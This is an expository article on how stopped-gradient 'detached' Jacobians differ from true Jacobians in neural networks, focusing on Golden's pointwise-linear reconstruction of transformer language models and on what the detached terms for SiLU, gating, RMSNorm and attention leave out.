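# How faithfully detached and modified gradients approximate a neural network's Jacobian

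## Jacobians, backpropagation and stopped gradients

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at a particular input. It describes how the outputs respond to small changes in that input. Interpretability researchers use it to find which parts of an input matter to a prediction and to trace how a small change affects each layer in turn.

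Some methods compute a different matrix in place of the Jacobian. They run the network as usual, but when computing derivatives they treat certain internal quantities as constants, even though these depend on the input. The resulting matrix can have convenient properties. For instance, multiplying it by the input may give back the network's output almost exactly. But it is generally not the Jacobian, and how much it differs depends on the network and on which quantities the method holds constant.

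### The Jacobian and the chain rule

Take a function f that turns a list x of n numbers into a list f(x) of m numbers. Its Jacobian J at x has m rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a small change δ in the input,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

The error in this approximation, divided by the length of δ, goes to zero as δ goes to zero. Only one matrix makes the error shrink this fast. The book *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses this to find derivatives by expanding f(x + δ). If the result is f(x) plus a matrix times δ plus an error that shrinks this fast, the matrix is the Jacobian.

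For example, let f(a, b) = (ab, a + 3b), at a = 2 and b = 5, where the output is (10, 17). The product ab changes at rate b = 5 as a changes, and at rate a = 2 as b changes, so the top row of the Jacobian J is (5, 2). The bottom row is (1, 3). If a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 0.1, the change predicted using J is (0.3, −0.2), which gives an output of (10.3, 16.8). The true output is (10.29, 16.8). The bottom row of J is the same at every input because a + 3b is linear, but the top row depends on the input and would be (1, 1) at a = b = 1.

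A network is a chain of layers, and by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, with the last layer leftmost. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies this to ordinary feedforward networks, where each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The Jacobian of such a layer is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the nonlinear function at each unit's current value. Moon's worked example is a network with one input and two units in each hidden layer. The derivatives of the first two units with respect to the input are 0.740 and −0.238. A unit in the next layer weights them by 0.8 and −0.4, which gives 0.687, and multiplying by that unit's own slope of 0.676 gives its derivative with respect to the input, 0.464. The slopes depend on the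 input, so the Jacobian has to be recomputed for each input.

### Derivatives without the matrix

Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to a program, using a derivative rule for each elementary operation, such as addition, multiplication or the exponential. It usually computes products with J or its transpose Jᵀ, and rarely builds J itself. Forward mode carries a direction v in the input space through the layers to obtain Jv, the response of the outputs to a small step along v. Reverse mode first runs the network, then works back from a vector u in the output space to obtain Jᵀu, the gradient of the sum of the outputs weighted by u. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in training, is reverse mode applied to a single number, the loss.

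In the example above, reverse mode with u = (1, 0) returns the top row (5, 2), and forward mode with v = (1, 0) returns the left column (5, 1). The full matrix can therefore be computed one row or one column at a time. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for differentiating programs, either kind of product takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function. Reverse mode also needs memory that grows with the depth of the computation, because the backward pass uses values from the forward pass.

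A language model's full Jacobian is slow to compute because it has so many rows. Llama 3.2 3B, a fairly small model, represents each piece of text by 3,072 numbers, so the part of the Jacobian that links one piece to the final output has over nine million entries and takes 3,072 backward passes. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing one output direction and computing only the product with J along it, which takes one pass for all the pieces of text together. Computing full matrices is still feasible. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three language models roughly the size of Llama 3.2 3B or larger, on 1,000 text samples.

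### Stopped gradients

Because the backward pass is assembled from local rules, a programmer can change one of them and leave the forward computation alone. The simplest change is to detach a value, or stop its gradient. In JAX the instruction is `stop_gradient`:

```python
f = lambda x: x * x                  # f(3.0) = 9.0, derivative 6.0
g = lambda x: x * stop_gradient(x)   # g(3.0) = 9.0, derivative 3.0
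```

Both functions return 9. The derivative of a product has two terms, one for the change in each factor. In the second line, the software treats one factor as a constant and drops the term for its change. JAX's documentation of the instruction gives an example in which the detach covers both factors, so the output is still 9 but the derivative is 0. The equivalent in PyTorch, another widely used library, is the `detach` method. According to the *torch.Tensor.detach* page, it blocks derivatives in forward mode as well as in reverse.

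The gradient can still be correct after a value is detached. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and JAX's implementation first subtracts the largest score from all of them. It stops the gradient through that maximum to save computation. Shifting every score by the same amount does not change the weights, so the derivative through the maximum is zero and stopping the gradient there does not change the result.

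In other cases, detaching part of a network can change the gradient substantially. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, detached the output of one component in three layers of the language model Gemma-4-12B, only at the positions that held image data. This left every forward value unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the resulting training gradient and the ordinary one was between 0.01 and 0.35 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

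### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each, called the token embedding. Tokens are discrete and can't change by small amounts, so the derivatives are with respect to the embeddings. The Jacobian consists of blocks, and *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) describes each block as the local linear effect of one input position on the output at one position.

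The model keeps one running vector per token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer that computes f from the stream h replaces h with h + f(h). The Jacobian of this update is therefore the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f, and the identity term carries any change in h directly to the updated stream, whatever the layer does.

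Three kinds of component in the layers matter here, and *GatedV* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) gives compact equations for all of them in a standard design.

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position it computes a value vector vⱼ by multiplying the (normalized) stream there by a fixed matrix, and its result at position i is a weighted sum of these:

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from a softmax over scores, and each score is the dot product of a query vector from position i and a key vector from position j. In a model that predicts the next token, the weights on later positions are zero. Yu and Zhou point out that the output is linear in the values when the weights are fixed, but that attention as a whole is nonlinear because the weights depend on the input.

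Normalization keeps the size of the stream under control. RMSNorm, the common form today, divides a vector by its root-mean-square:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε).

Here γ is a learned vector of scales, ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶ in Yu and Zhou's models) that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of x first. Models apply normalization often. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that use RMSNorm both before and after their main components and also normalize queries and keys.

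The feedforward layer works on each token separately. In most recent models it is gated, meaning that it computes two vectors from its input z and multiplies them together:

FFN(z) = [SiLU(zW₁) ⊙ (zW₂)] W₃,

where SiLU(t) = t · sigmoid(t), a smooth curve close to zero for very negative t and close to t for large positive t. The name SwiGLU refers to this particular combination.

Each of these components multiplies a term that is linear in its input (the values, the vector x, the product zW₂) by a factor that also depends on the input (the attention weights, the normalization scale, the SiLU gate). Detaching the second factor makes the component act as a fixed matrix in the backward pass. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this throughout a language model. Automatic differentiation then returns the detached Jacobian, written J⁺.

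### Euler's theorem

Why should a matrix of derivatives, which is about changes, ever reproduce an output? For some functions the answer is a theorem of Euler's. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, that is, f(cx) = cᵏ f(x). Differentiate both sides with respect to c and set c = 1. The left side becomes Jx and the right side k f(x), so

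Jx = k f(x).

In the two-input function from earlier, the output ab has degree 2, because doubling both inputs quadruples it, and the output a + 3b has degree 1. At the input (2, 5), the outputs are 10 and 17. Multiplying J by this input gives (20, 17), so the first entry is twice the first output and the second entry equals the second output.

Degree 1 is the useful case because the Jacobian times the input then equals the output. A network is homogeneous of degree 1 if it has no bias terms and its nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this from the fact that ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for positive c. ReLU has no ordinary derivative at zero, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the identity still holds for such networks with a suitable generalized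 derivative. Conversely, only networks that are homogeneous of degree 1 have a true Jacobian J that satisfies Jx = f(x) at every input x.

Transformers are not homogeneous of degree 1. RMSNorm, ignoring ε, has degree 0, so doubling its input leaves its output unchanged. By Euler's theorem, Jx = 0, which means that the true Jacobian of a normalization layer maps the layer's own input to zero. SiLU has no degree, because its sigmoid factor changes as the input grows. The plain derivative therefore does not provide a matrix that gives a transformer's output when multiplied by its input. Detaching is one way to get such a matrix.

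Even a mathematically exact matrix reproduces an output only up to rounding error. Lee gives the relative rounding step as about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 7.8 × 10⁻³ in the 16-bit bfloat16 format.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

A researcher who calls such a matrix faithful to the network may mean that multiplying it by the input reproduces the network's output. Golden tests this and finds that J⁺ reproduces the output but the ordinary Jacobian does not. He adds that the match holds only at the input where he computed the matrix, not at nearby inputs.

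A matrix can also be called faithful if it matches the network's derivative. This standard concerns the network's behavior at nearby inputs, and the Jacobian meets it by definition. Fernando and Guitchounts use this standard to distinguish their exact Jacobians from the "approximate or aggregate linearizations" of earlier work, in which they include Golden's.

The word can also concern interventions, meaning changes that are not small, such as deleting a word from the input or replacing an internal value. Liu and colleagues use it this way. They rank a prompt's tokens by influence, replace the top-ranked embeddings with zeros and record how far the probability of the correct next token falls. They chose this test because a ranking can agree with the gradient locally and still miss the tokens that the prediction depends on.

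These standards can disagree even for f(a, b) = (ab, a + 3b). Detach a inside the product, and the top row of the matrix changes from (5, 2) to (0, 2). Multiplied by the input (2, 5), the new matrix gives (10, 17), which is exactly the output, whereas J gave (20, 17). The table compares what the two matrices predict for the product ab, which starts at 10, when the inputs change. (They agree on the other output.)

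| Change to the input | True value of ab | Predicted with J | Predicted with J⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a up by 0.1, b down by 0.1 | 10.29 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| a set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| a and b both set to 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

For the small change, the true derivative J is nearly right and J⁺ has the wrong sign. J also correctly predicts the effect of removing a alone, which J⁺ misses completely. When both inputs go to zero, J⁺ gives the correct value and J overshoots by 10.

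## How a detached Jacobian reproduces a language model's output

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output equals the true Jacobian times the input, f(x) = J(x)x, with nothing detached. Researchers used this identity to interpret image networks before James Golden adapted it to language models, for which it doesn't hold.

### ReLU networks without biases

At a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network amounts to multiplying by one matrix and adding one constant vector. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, write the output for an input y as

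f(y) = A(y) y + b(y),

where A(y) is the true Jacobian at y and b(y), the net bias, collects the effects of all the bias terms. Take a single unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 3 it outputs 5 and its slope is 2, so the slope times the input is 6, which misses the output by the bias. Without the −1, the unit outputs 6 and the match is exact.

Removing the biases made the Jacobian easy to interpret, but Mohan and colleagues also did it to make their photo-denoising networks more robust. The versions with biases failed at noise levels outside the training range, where the net bias also grew sharply. A bias-free network trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) still worked well at 90.

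In a bias-free network, each output pixel is the product of one row of A(y) with the noisy image, and the row shows how heavily the network weights each input pixel. The rows turned out to be local averages that cover a wider area when there is more noise and avoid blurring across object edges.

The researchers also computed the singular value decomposition of A(y), which splits a matrix into a sum of terms. Each term measures the input along one direction (a right singular vector), multiplies the result by a number (the singular value) and outputs it along another direction (a left singular vector). Most of the singular values were close to zero, so the network discarded most of the noisy image. On patches of 1,600 pixels, the number of dimensions it kept, estimated as the sum of squared singular values, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

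Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, apply the same identity to the denoisers inside image generators. The Jacobian of a denoiser is roughly symmetric, so the same directions eₖ can serve for input and output:

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

The network multiplies the part of the image along each direction eₖ by a factor λₖ. Small changes to the noisy image are scaled by the same factors, so if λₖ is near zero, a small change along eₖ hardly affects the output. For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the variance of the noise.

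In a bias-free ReLU network, the Jacobian at a given input both reproduces the output and gives the true response to small changes in that input. In *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, Golden, Sandler and York (2025) tested its usefulness on simulated genetic data, where they knew the true effects. They averaged the Jacobian over the test inputs and accurately recovered each gene's individual effect. By averaging over combinations of gene variants, they also recovered the interactions between pairs of genes.

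### Writing a transformer as A(x)x

Golden (2025) extends the identity to transformers in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, previously a preprint titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden writes every operation in the model as a product A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) contains the factors to detach. With those factors detached at an input x*, the operation's derivative is A(x*), and multiplying it by x* returns the operation's output.

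For RMSNorm, the matrix A(x) divides by the root-mean-square and applies the learned scales. It is enough to detach x where the code computes the size of the vector:

```python
def rms_norm(x):
    size = (x.detach() ** 2).mean(-1, keepdim=True)
    return gamma * x / (size + eps).sqrt()
```

For x = (1, 7), with the learned scales equal to 1 and ε equal to zero, the root-mean-square is 5 and the output is (0.2, 1.4). The detached Jacobian is the identity matrix divided by 5, and multiplying it by x also gives (0.2, 1.4). Multiplying the true Jacobian by x gives (0, 0).

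The function SiLU(t) = t · sigmoid(t) already has the required form. At t = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. With the sigmoid detached, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 returns the output. The true slope is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182.

Detaching the sigmoid is not enough in a gated feedforward layer, which computes SiLU(zW₁) ⊙ (zW₂). Both zW₁ and zW₂ would still vary with the input, so the layer would have degree 2 and its Jacobian would return twice the output. Golden therefore detaches the whole of SiLU(zW₁) and differentiates only zW₂. (Detaching the sigmoid and zW₂ instead would also reproduce the output, but with a different matrix.)

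In attention, the method detaches the output of the softmax. Derivatives then flow through the values but not through the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues had already frozen attention this way to analyze small models without feedforward layers.

The remaining operations are multiplications by weight matrices and additions to the residual stream, which are already linear. The method requires a model without bias terms on the differentiated path, because multiplying the Jacobian by the input leaves out the constant that a bias adds. Many open-weight language models meet this condition.

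If every step equals a fixed matrix times its input, so does the whole chain. For a prompt with embeddings x₀, …, xₖ, the result is one matrix per token:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ.

Here y is the output embedding, the final vector from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. Each Jᵢ⁺ multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt because the detached factors do. Golden illustrates this with Llama 3.2 3B. When the input is only the beginning-of-text token, the sum has one term and the model predicts "The". Adding "The" to the input adds a second term and also changes the matrix for the beginning-of-text token.

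### Models and computing cost

The main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Gemma 3 4B continues it with "Golden" (Marin County lies at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge), Llama 3.2 3B with "most" and Qwen 3 14B with "only". Golden also applied the method to versions of Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek R1, and the preprint includes Llama 3.3 70B with its weights compressed to four bits.

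Computing the detached Jacobian takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the output, the same as computing the ordinary Jacobian. For a prompt of eight tokens, Golden reports about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B in 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Qwen 3 14B took 20 seconds in 64-bit arithmetic on a 40 GB GPU. At that precision, the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model fill about 112 GB, so the GPU can't have held them all at once in 64-bit form.

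For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the largest singular values and their vectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by a matrix and its transpose. Automatic differentiation computes both products without building the matrix. With Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens. Golden also reached more than 400 tokens on an 80 GB GPU by computing only the top vector for each token. The few terms this method finds no longer reproduce the output precisely.

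### How exact the reconstruction is

The two versions of the paper define the error differently. In the preprint, Golden subtracts the reconstruction from the output embedding and divides the standard deviation of the difference's coordinates by the standard deviation of the output's coordinates. A reconstruction that was off by the same amount in every coordinate would therefore have zero error. The published version divides the length of the difference by the length of the output, so such a shift does count as an error.

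| Arithmetic | Relative rounding step | Reported error | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (float16) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻³ | ratio of standard deviations |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁶ | ratio of standard deviations |
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁴ | ratio of lengths |

The error shrinks along with the rounding step, by about eleven orders of magnitude from the first row to the last, which supports Golden's claim that the reconstruction is exact apart from rounding. If the reconstruction left out part of the computation, the error would stop shrinking at some point, however precise the arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, the coordinates also agree within a tolerance of 10⁻¹³. The paper describes this tolerance as about 50 times the rounding step, but it is about 450 times. The figure of 50 fits the measured error of 10⁻¹⁴.

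Golden demonstrates the match only on individual prompts, but the algebra guarantees it at every input, so the test mainly confirms that the code detaches the right terms.

The ordinary Jacobian fails the same test. Golden plots its reconstructions for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 14B against the true outputs, and they are far off, though he gives no figure for the error. This doesn't mean the derivatives are wrong, because a tangent line generally needs an intercept as well as a slope. The ordinary Jacobian J reproduces the output at x* exactly if one adds the constant vector f(x*) − Jx*, whereas the detached Jacobian reconstructs the output without a constant. In a ReLU network, the net bias of Mohan and colleagues plays the same role as the constant added to Jx*.

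### Singular values and decoded words

Golden applies the singular value decomposition to each token's matrix, as Mohan and colleagues did for denoisers. He summarizes the singular values S₁, S₂, … by their stable rank,

R = (Σᵢ Sᵢ²) / S_max²,

which is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and n if there are n equal ones and the rest are zero. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For later tokens, the values were higher in Qwen than in Llama. Golden concludes that language models work in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

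A low stable rank is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01, although it acts along 101 independent directions. The directions with small singular values can still contribute much of the output if the embedding lies mostly along them. The first token may also be unusual, since Golden finds that its matrix has the largest singular values and suggests that information about position is mixed into it.

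The same analysis works for the layers inside a model. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to a layer's output falls with depth. At layer 11, the map's top two singular vectors begin to turn toward those of the final layer's map.

Golden interprets the singular vectors by translating them into words. He uses the model's final step to convert a left singular vector into scores for output tokens, and he matches a right singular vector to the input embeddings closest to it in direction. For the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the left vectors give plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The right vectors give "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and also words with no clear connection to the prompt.

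In Qwen 3 14B, the words become intelligible around layer 25, where "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appear, and the prediction "only" becomes prominent later. Golden leaves out the early layers because their words make no sense. Some of his interpretations are generous. For example, he describes Kuwait, the Nile, Edmonton, Saskatchewan and Tulsa, which appear in the final layer's lists, as locations with notable bridges.

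He also compares Llama and Qwen on the 100 short phrases. For 38 of them, Qwen's vectors contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The fresh bread smelled", one vector consisted largely of Chinese words for smelling and fragrance. For 33 phrases, a Qwen vector consisted mainly of word fragments such as "-ing" and "-ness".

None of these results has been shown to be specific to the detached Jacobian, J⁺. Golden compares J⁺ with the true Jacobian only on reconstruction, not on stable rank or decoded words. The true Jacobian of the same model might have an equally low stable rank and decode to much the same words.

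Other work gives some reason to expect meaningful results from ordinary derivatives too. Liu and colleagues used them to trace Llama 3.2's prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes J-Lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activations into words using Jacobians averaged over many texts. The reviewer was impressed that J-Lens could show a model recognizing a fluorescent protein from its amino acid sequence. Neither method decodes the singular vectors of a single prompt's Jacobian, so these results are not a direct comparison.

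### Steering experiments

Golden also uses the detached Jacobian to change what a model writes. He computes the matrix for an intermediate layer L on a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". He then applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixes the result into that layer's normal activation:

f_L = λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J_L⁺(x_steer) x_new.

The rest of the model runs as usual. The paper gives one example for each of three models and calls these examples pilot results. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about a trip to Arizona with a plan to hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B wrote about a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

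Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures real semantic representations. In a 2026 comment on the J-Lens review, Golden also attributes the success of steering to the operators being "exact and not approximations". But the matrix is exact only for the phrase that produced it, and steering applies it to the embeddings of a different phrase.

The steering effect may have a simpler explanation. If one singular value dominates, the matrix sends almost any input along the same left singular vector, and only the amount varies. Applying the matrix would then be much like ordinary steering, which adds a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to the activation. The examples include only the steered text and the model's normal text, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation. A useful test would be to apply the true Jacobian and an ordinary steering vector to the same prompts, with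 changes of equal size.

### From "locally linear" to "pointwise linear"

Between the preprint and the published version, Golden dropped "locally linear" from the title and began to call the map "pointwise linear". The new term is more accurate, although the preprint had already limited the claim to a single input. Golden says that even a short distance from that input, the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different because the manifold is highly curved".

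A single unit shows the difference from a ReLU network. At t = 2, a ReLU has slope 1, and multiplying any positive t by 1 gives the right output. SiLU has a detached slope of 0.881 at t = 2, where its output is 1.762. At t = 2.1, multiplying by the same slope gives 1.850, but the true output is 1.871, so the detached slope accounts for only about four-fifths of the increase.

Golden argues that behavior at nearby inputs matters less for language models, because points between token embeddings never occur as real inputs. This is a reasonable objection to relying on small changes in the embeddings, but it doesn't make the detached Jacobian valid for other real prompts. Replacing one word changes the attention weights, normalization scales and gates, which also changes the matrices for the words that stayed the same.

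## What the detached Jacobian leaves out

In a component of the form f(x) = A(x)x, a small change δ in the input affects the output in two ways. The matrix A(x) acts on the change, and the matrix itself also changes. By the product rule,

Jδ = A(x)δ + (∂A)x,

where ∂A is the rate at which A changes as x moves along δ. Detaching A sets ∂A to zero, which leaves J⁺δ = A(x)δ. The omitted term is therefore

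(J − J⁺)δ = (∂A)x.

In a ReLU network without biases, A stays the same at nearby inputs, so the detached Jacobian omits nothing. In a transformer, A changes continuously with the input, and the detached Jacobian leaves out the effect of that change.

Euler's theorem gives the omitted term in the direction of x. Since J⁺x = f(x), the omitted term applied to x is Jx − f(x), which equals (k − 1)f(x) for a homogeneous function of degree k. This is −f(x) for RMSNorm, which has degree 0, and f(x) for a product of two linear factors, which has degree 2. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes detaching to remove this difference between Jx and f(x), so that the scores assigned to the inputs add up to the output.

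The table gives both terms for each component when its input changes by a small amount δ. σ is the sigmoid, g and u are the two numbers that a gated unit multiplies, r is the root-mean-square of x, and pⱼ, sⱼ and vⱼ are the attention weights, scores and values at one position. A bar marks an average weighted by pⱼ.

| Component | Kept in J⁺ | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU(t) | σ(t) δt | t σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) δt |
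| Gated unit, SiLU(g) · u | SiLU(g) δu | SiLU′(g) u δg |
| RMSNorm | δx / r | −(xᵀδx / ‖x‖²) x / r |
| Attention | Σⱼ pⱼ δvⱼ | Σⱼ pⱼ (δsⱼ − δs̄) vⱼ |

### Activations and gates

At t = −2, the sigmoid is 0.119, so the detached slope of SiLU (also known as Swish) is +0.119. The omitted part is −0.210, which makes the true slope −0.091, with the opposite sign. If t rises from −2 to −1.9, SiLU falls from −0.238 to −0.247, but the detached slope predicts a rise of 0.012.

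SiLU decreases until t reaches about −1.28, then increases. The detached slope is the sigmoid, which is always positive, so it has the wrong sign everywhere below −1.28. The omitted part of the slope is largest at t = ±1.54, where its size is 0.22. It is zero at t = 0 and approaches zero for large positive or negative t.

Gated layers lose more of the derivative because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For the product ab at (2, 3), the true gradient is (3, 2), and its dot product with the input is 12, not the actual output of 6. Detaching a gives the gradient (0, 2), detaching b gives (3, 0), and halving the true gradient gives (1.5, 1). All three reconstruct 6, so matching the output doesn't determine which part of the derivative to drop.

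In a gated unit, Golden's method drops the derivative through the gate. Suppose g = 2 and the layer's input grows by 1%, so that g and u both grow by 1%. The unit's output then grows by about 2.24%, with 1% coming from u and 1.24% from the gate, but J⁺ predicts only the 1% from u. If a change in the input raises g but not u, J⁺ predicts no change in the output.

The omitted part is small when u is close to zero or when the gate is nearly closed (g is very negative). When the gate is wide open (g is large and positive), the slope of SiLU is close to 1, so the omitted part is about u δg, whereas in a plain SiLU it would vanish.

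### Normalization

RMSNorm divides x by r. A small change δ changes r at the rate xᵀδ/(dr), where d is the number of coordinates. Putting this into the product rule, and ignoring the small constant ε and the learned scales, gives

J = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),  J⁺ = I/r.

The matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² projects a perturbation onto x. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) describes RMSNorm as a "radial filter" because, to first order, it removes the part of a perturbation along x and passes on the perpendicular part. *Chaos in reason* (2026) adds that this counteracts growth in a network, because if earlier layers have stretched the stream, normalization removes the part along x and shrinks the rest. J⁺ includes the shrinking but not the removal of the part along x.

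By a common measure, the two matrices are almost the same. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the difference J − J⁺ it is 1/r, and for J it is √(d − 1)/r, so the relative difference is

1/√(d − 1).

At d = 3,072, the width of Llama 3.2 3B, this is 1.8%. Along x, however, the matrices differ completely, because Jx = 0 while J⁺x is the whole output.

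In other directions, the error of J⁺ depends on the angle between δ and x. The error is about 10% of the true response when the cosine of that angle is 0.1, 58% when it is 0.5, and more than 200% when it is 0.9. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02, so J⁺ is accurate for most directions. But researchers often test directions that are not random. Shrinking a token's embedding toward zero moves it exactly along x. Removing the contribution of a component that wrote much of the residual stream can also cause a large change along x.

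When the constant ε is included, as in the derivation in *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025), Jx equals ε/r² times the output instead of exactly zero. For ε = 10⁻⁶, that is a millionth of the output at r = 1 and 1% of it at r = 0.01.

LayerNorm has one more term, because it also subtracts the mean. According to *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019), its Jacobian without learned scales is

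(1/s)(I − yyᵀ/d − 11ᵀ/d),

where s is the standard deviation of the input, y is the normalized output and 1 is a vector of ones. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so a method that detaches only s keeps the last term and omits the one with yyᵀ.

Detaching a normalization layer's statistics leaves nothing out of the Jacobian if those statistics don't depend on the current input. Shen and Li (2026), in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks*, show that a normalization layer with frozen statistics has a fixed diagonal Jacobian, and they describe the resulting backward pass as exact. It is exact for batch normalization in evaluation mode, which divides by values stored during training. They also list LayerNorm, but LayerNorm computes its scale from the current input, so freezing the scale leaves out part of the true derivative.

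### Does the normalization term matter?

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, tested how the omitted term affects the Jacobian's effective rank, roughly the number of directions along which a matrix acts appreciably. The networks were untrained, 256 units wide, and normalized the residual stream after every addition. Their effective rank fell sharply with depth. To test whether this was because each normalization removes a direction, Everett detached the scale, which prevents the removal. The rank fell just as before. The removal accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank, or about one direction in 256.

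The same kind of term had a clear effect in training. Many recent models normalize each query and key before computing the attention scores. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, trained a six-layer language model of 17.65 million parameters with and without detaching the query's root-mean-square. Detaching it raised the test loss by 0.060, which is an increase of about 6% in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The loss was higher in all six pairs of runs. Detaching the key's root-mean-square raised the test loss by 0.053.

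This is surprising at first, because the detach changes the gradient for q only along q itself. A step along q changes its length, which the normalization then divides out. If each query were a separate parameter, the detach would have no first-order effect on the normalized queries.

The model computes every token's query as q = W_Q x, using the same matrix W_Q. An update to W_Q that only lengthens one token's query therefore also changes the direction of other tokens' queries. By the end of training, the part of the gradient difference that changes the direction of W_Q had grown to about half the size of the ordinary gradient.

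The difference also reaches earlier layers. For the input x, it is proportional to W_QᵀW_Q x. This vector generally does not point along x, so the preceding normalization doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues measured this upstream part at about 0.1 to 0.2 times the size of the ordinary gradient. No weights change in a Jacobian with respect to the inputs, so the upstream part is the one that matters there.

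To separate the effects, they trained models with only some parts of the difference. Keeping just the part that lengthens W_Q made the matrix 3.5 times as large as normal but barely changed the loss. Keeping the other parts raised the loss by 0.074. But when the model could also learn a scale for the normalized queries, the loss gap was only 0.003, with a confidence interval that included zero, even though those parts were about as large as before. The size of an omitted term therefore does not reliably predict its effect on training.

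### Attention weights

Frozen attention keeps the effect of the input on the values and omits its effect on the weights. When the scores change by δsⱼ, the softmax changes each weight by

δpⱼ = pⱼ(δsⱼ − δs̄),

where δs̄ is the weighted average of the score changes. A weight rises only if its score rises by more than this average. Since the weight changes add up to zero, subtracting the attention output v̄ from every value makes no difference, and the omitted term becomes

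Σⱼ pⱼ (δsⱼ − δs̄)(vⱼ − v̄).

This is the covariance between the score changes and the values. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for the backward pass. The gradient for score j is pⱼ(aⱼ − ā), where aⱼ is the dot product of vⱼ with the incoming gradient. These gradients also sum to zero, so shifting all the keys by the same vector has no effect.

Take two keys with values 1 and −1, and let p be the weight on the first. The output is 2p − 1. Its slope with respect to the difference between the two scores is

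2p(1 − p),

all of which frozen attention omits. The slope is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. If the values are 1 and 0.9 instead, it is only 0.025 even at p = 0.5, because it hardly matters which key gets the weight.

The omitted term is therefore small when nearly all the weight is on one key, when the attended values are similar, or when the scores rise and fall together. But even when the slope is small, a larger change in the scores can have a large effect. In the first example, reducing the score difference by 4.6 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5 and the output from 0.98 to 0. The true slope predicts a drop of only 0.09, so J and J⁺ nearly agree here, but both miss most of the effect.

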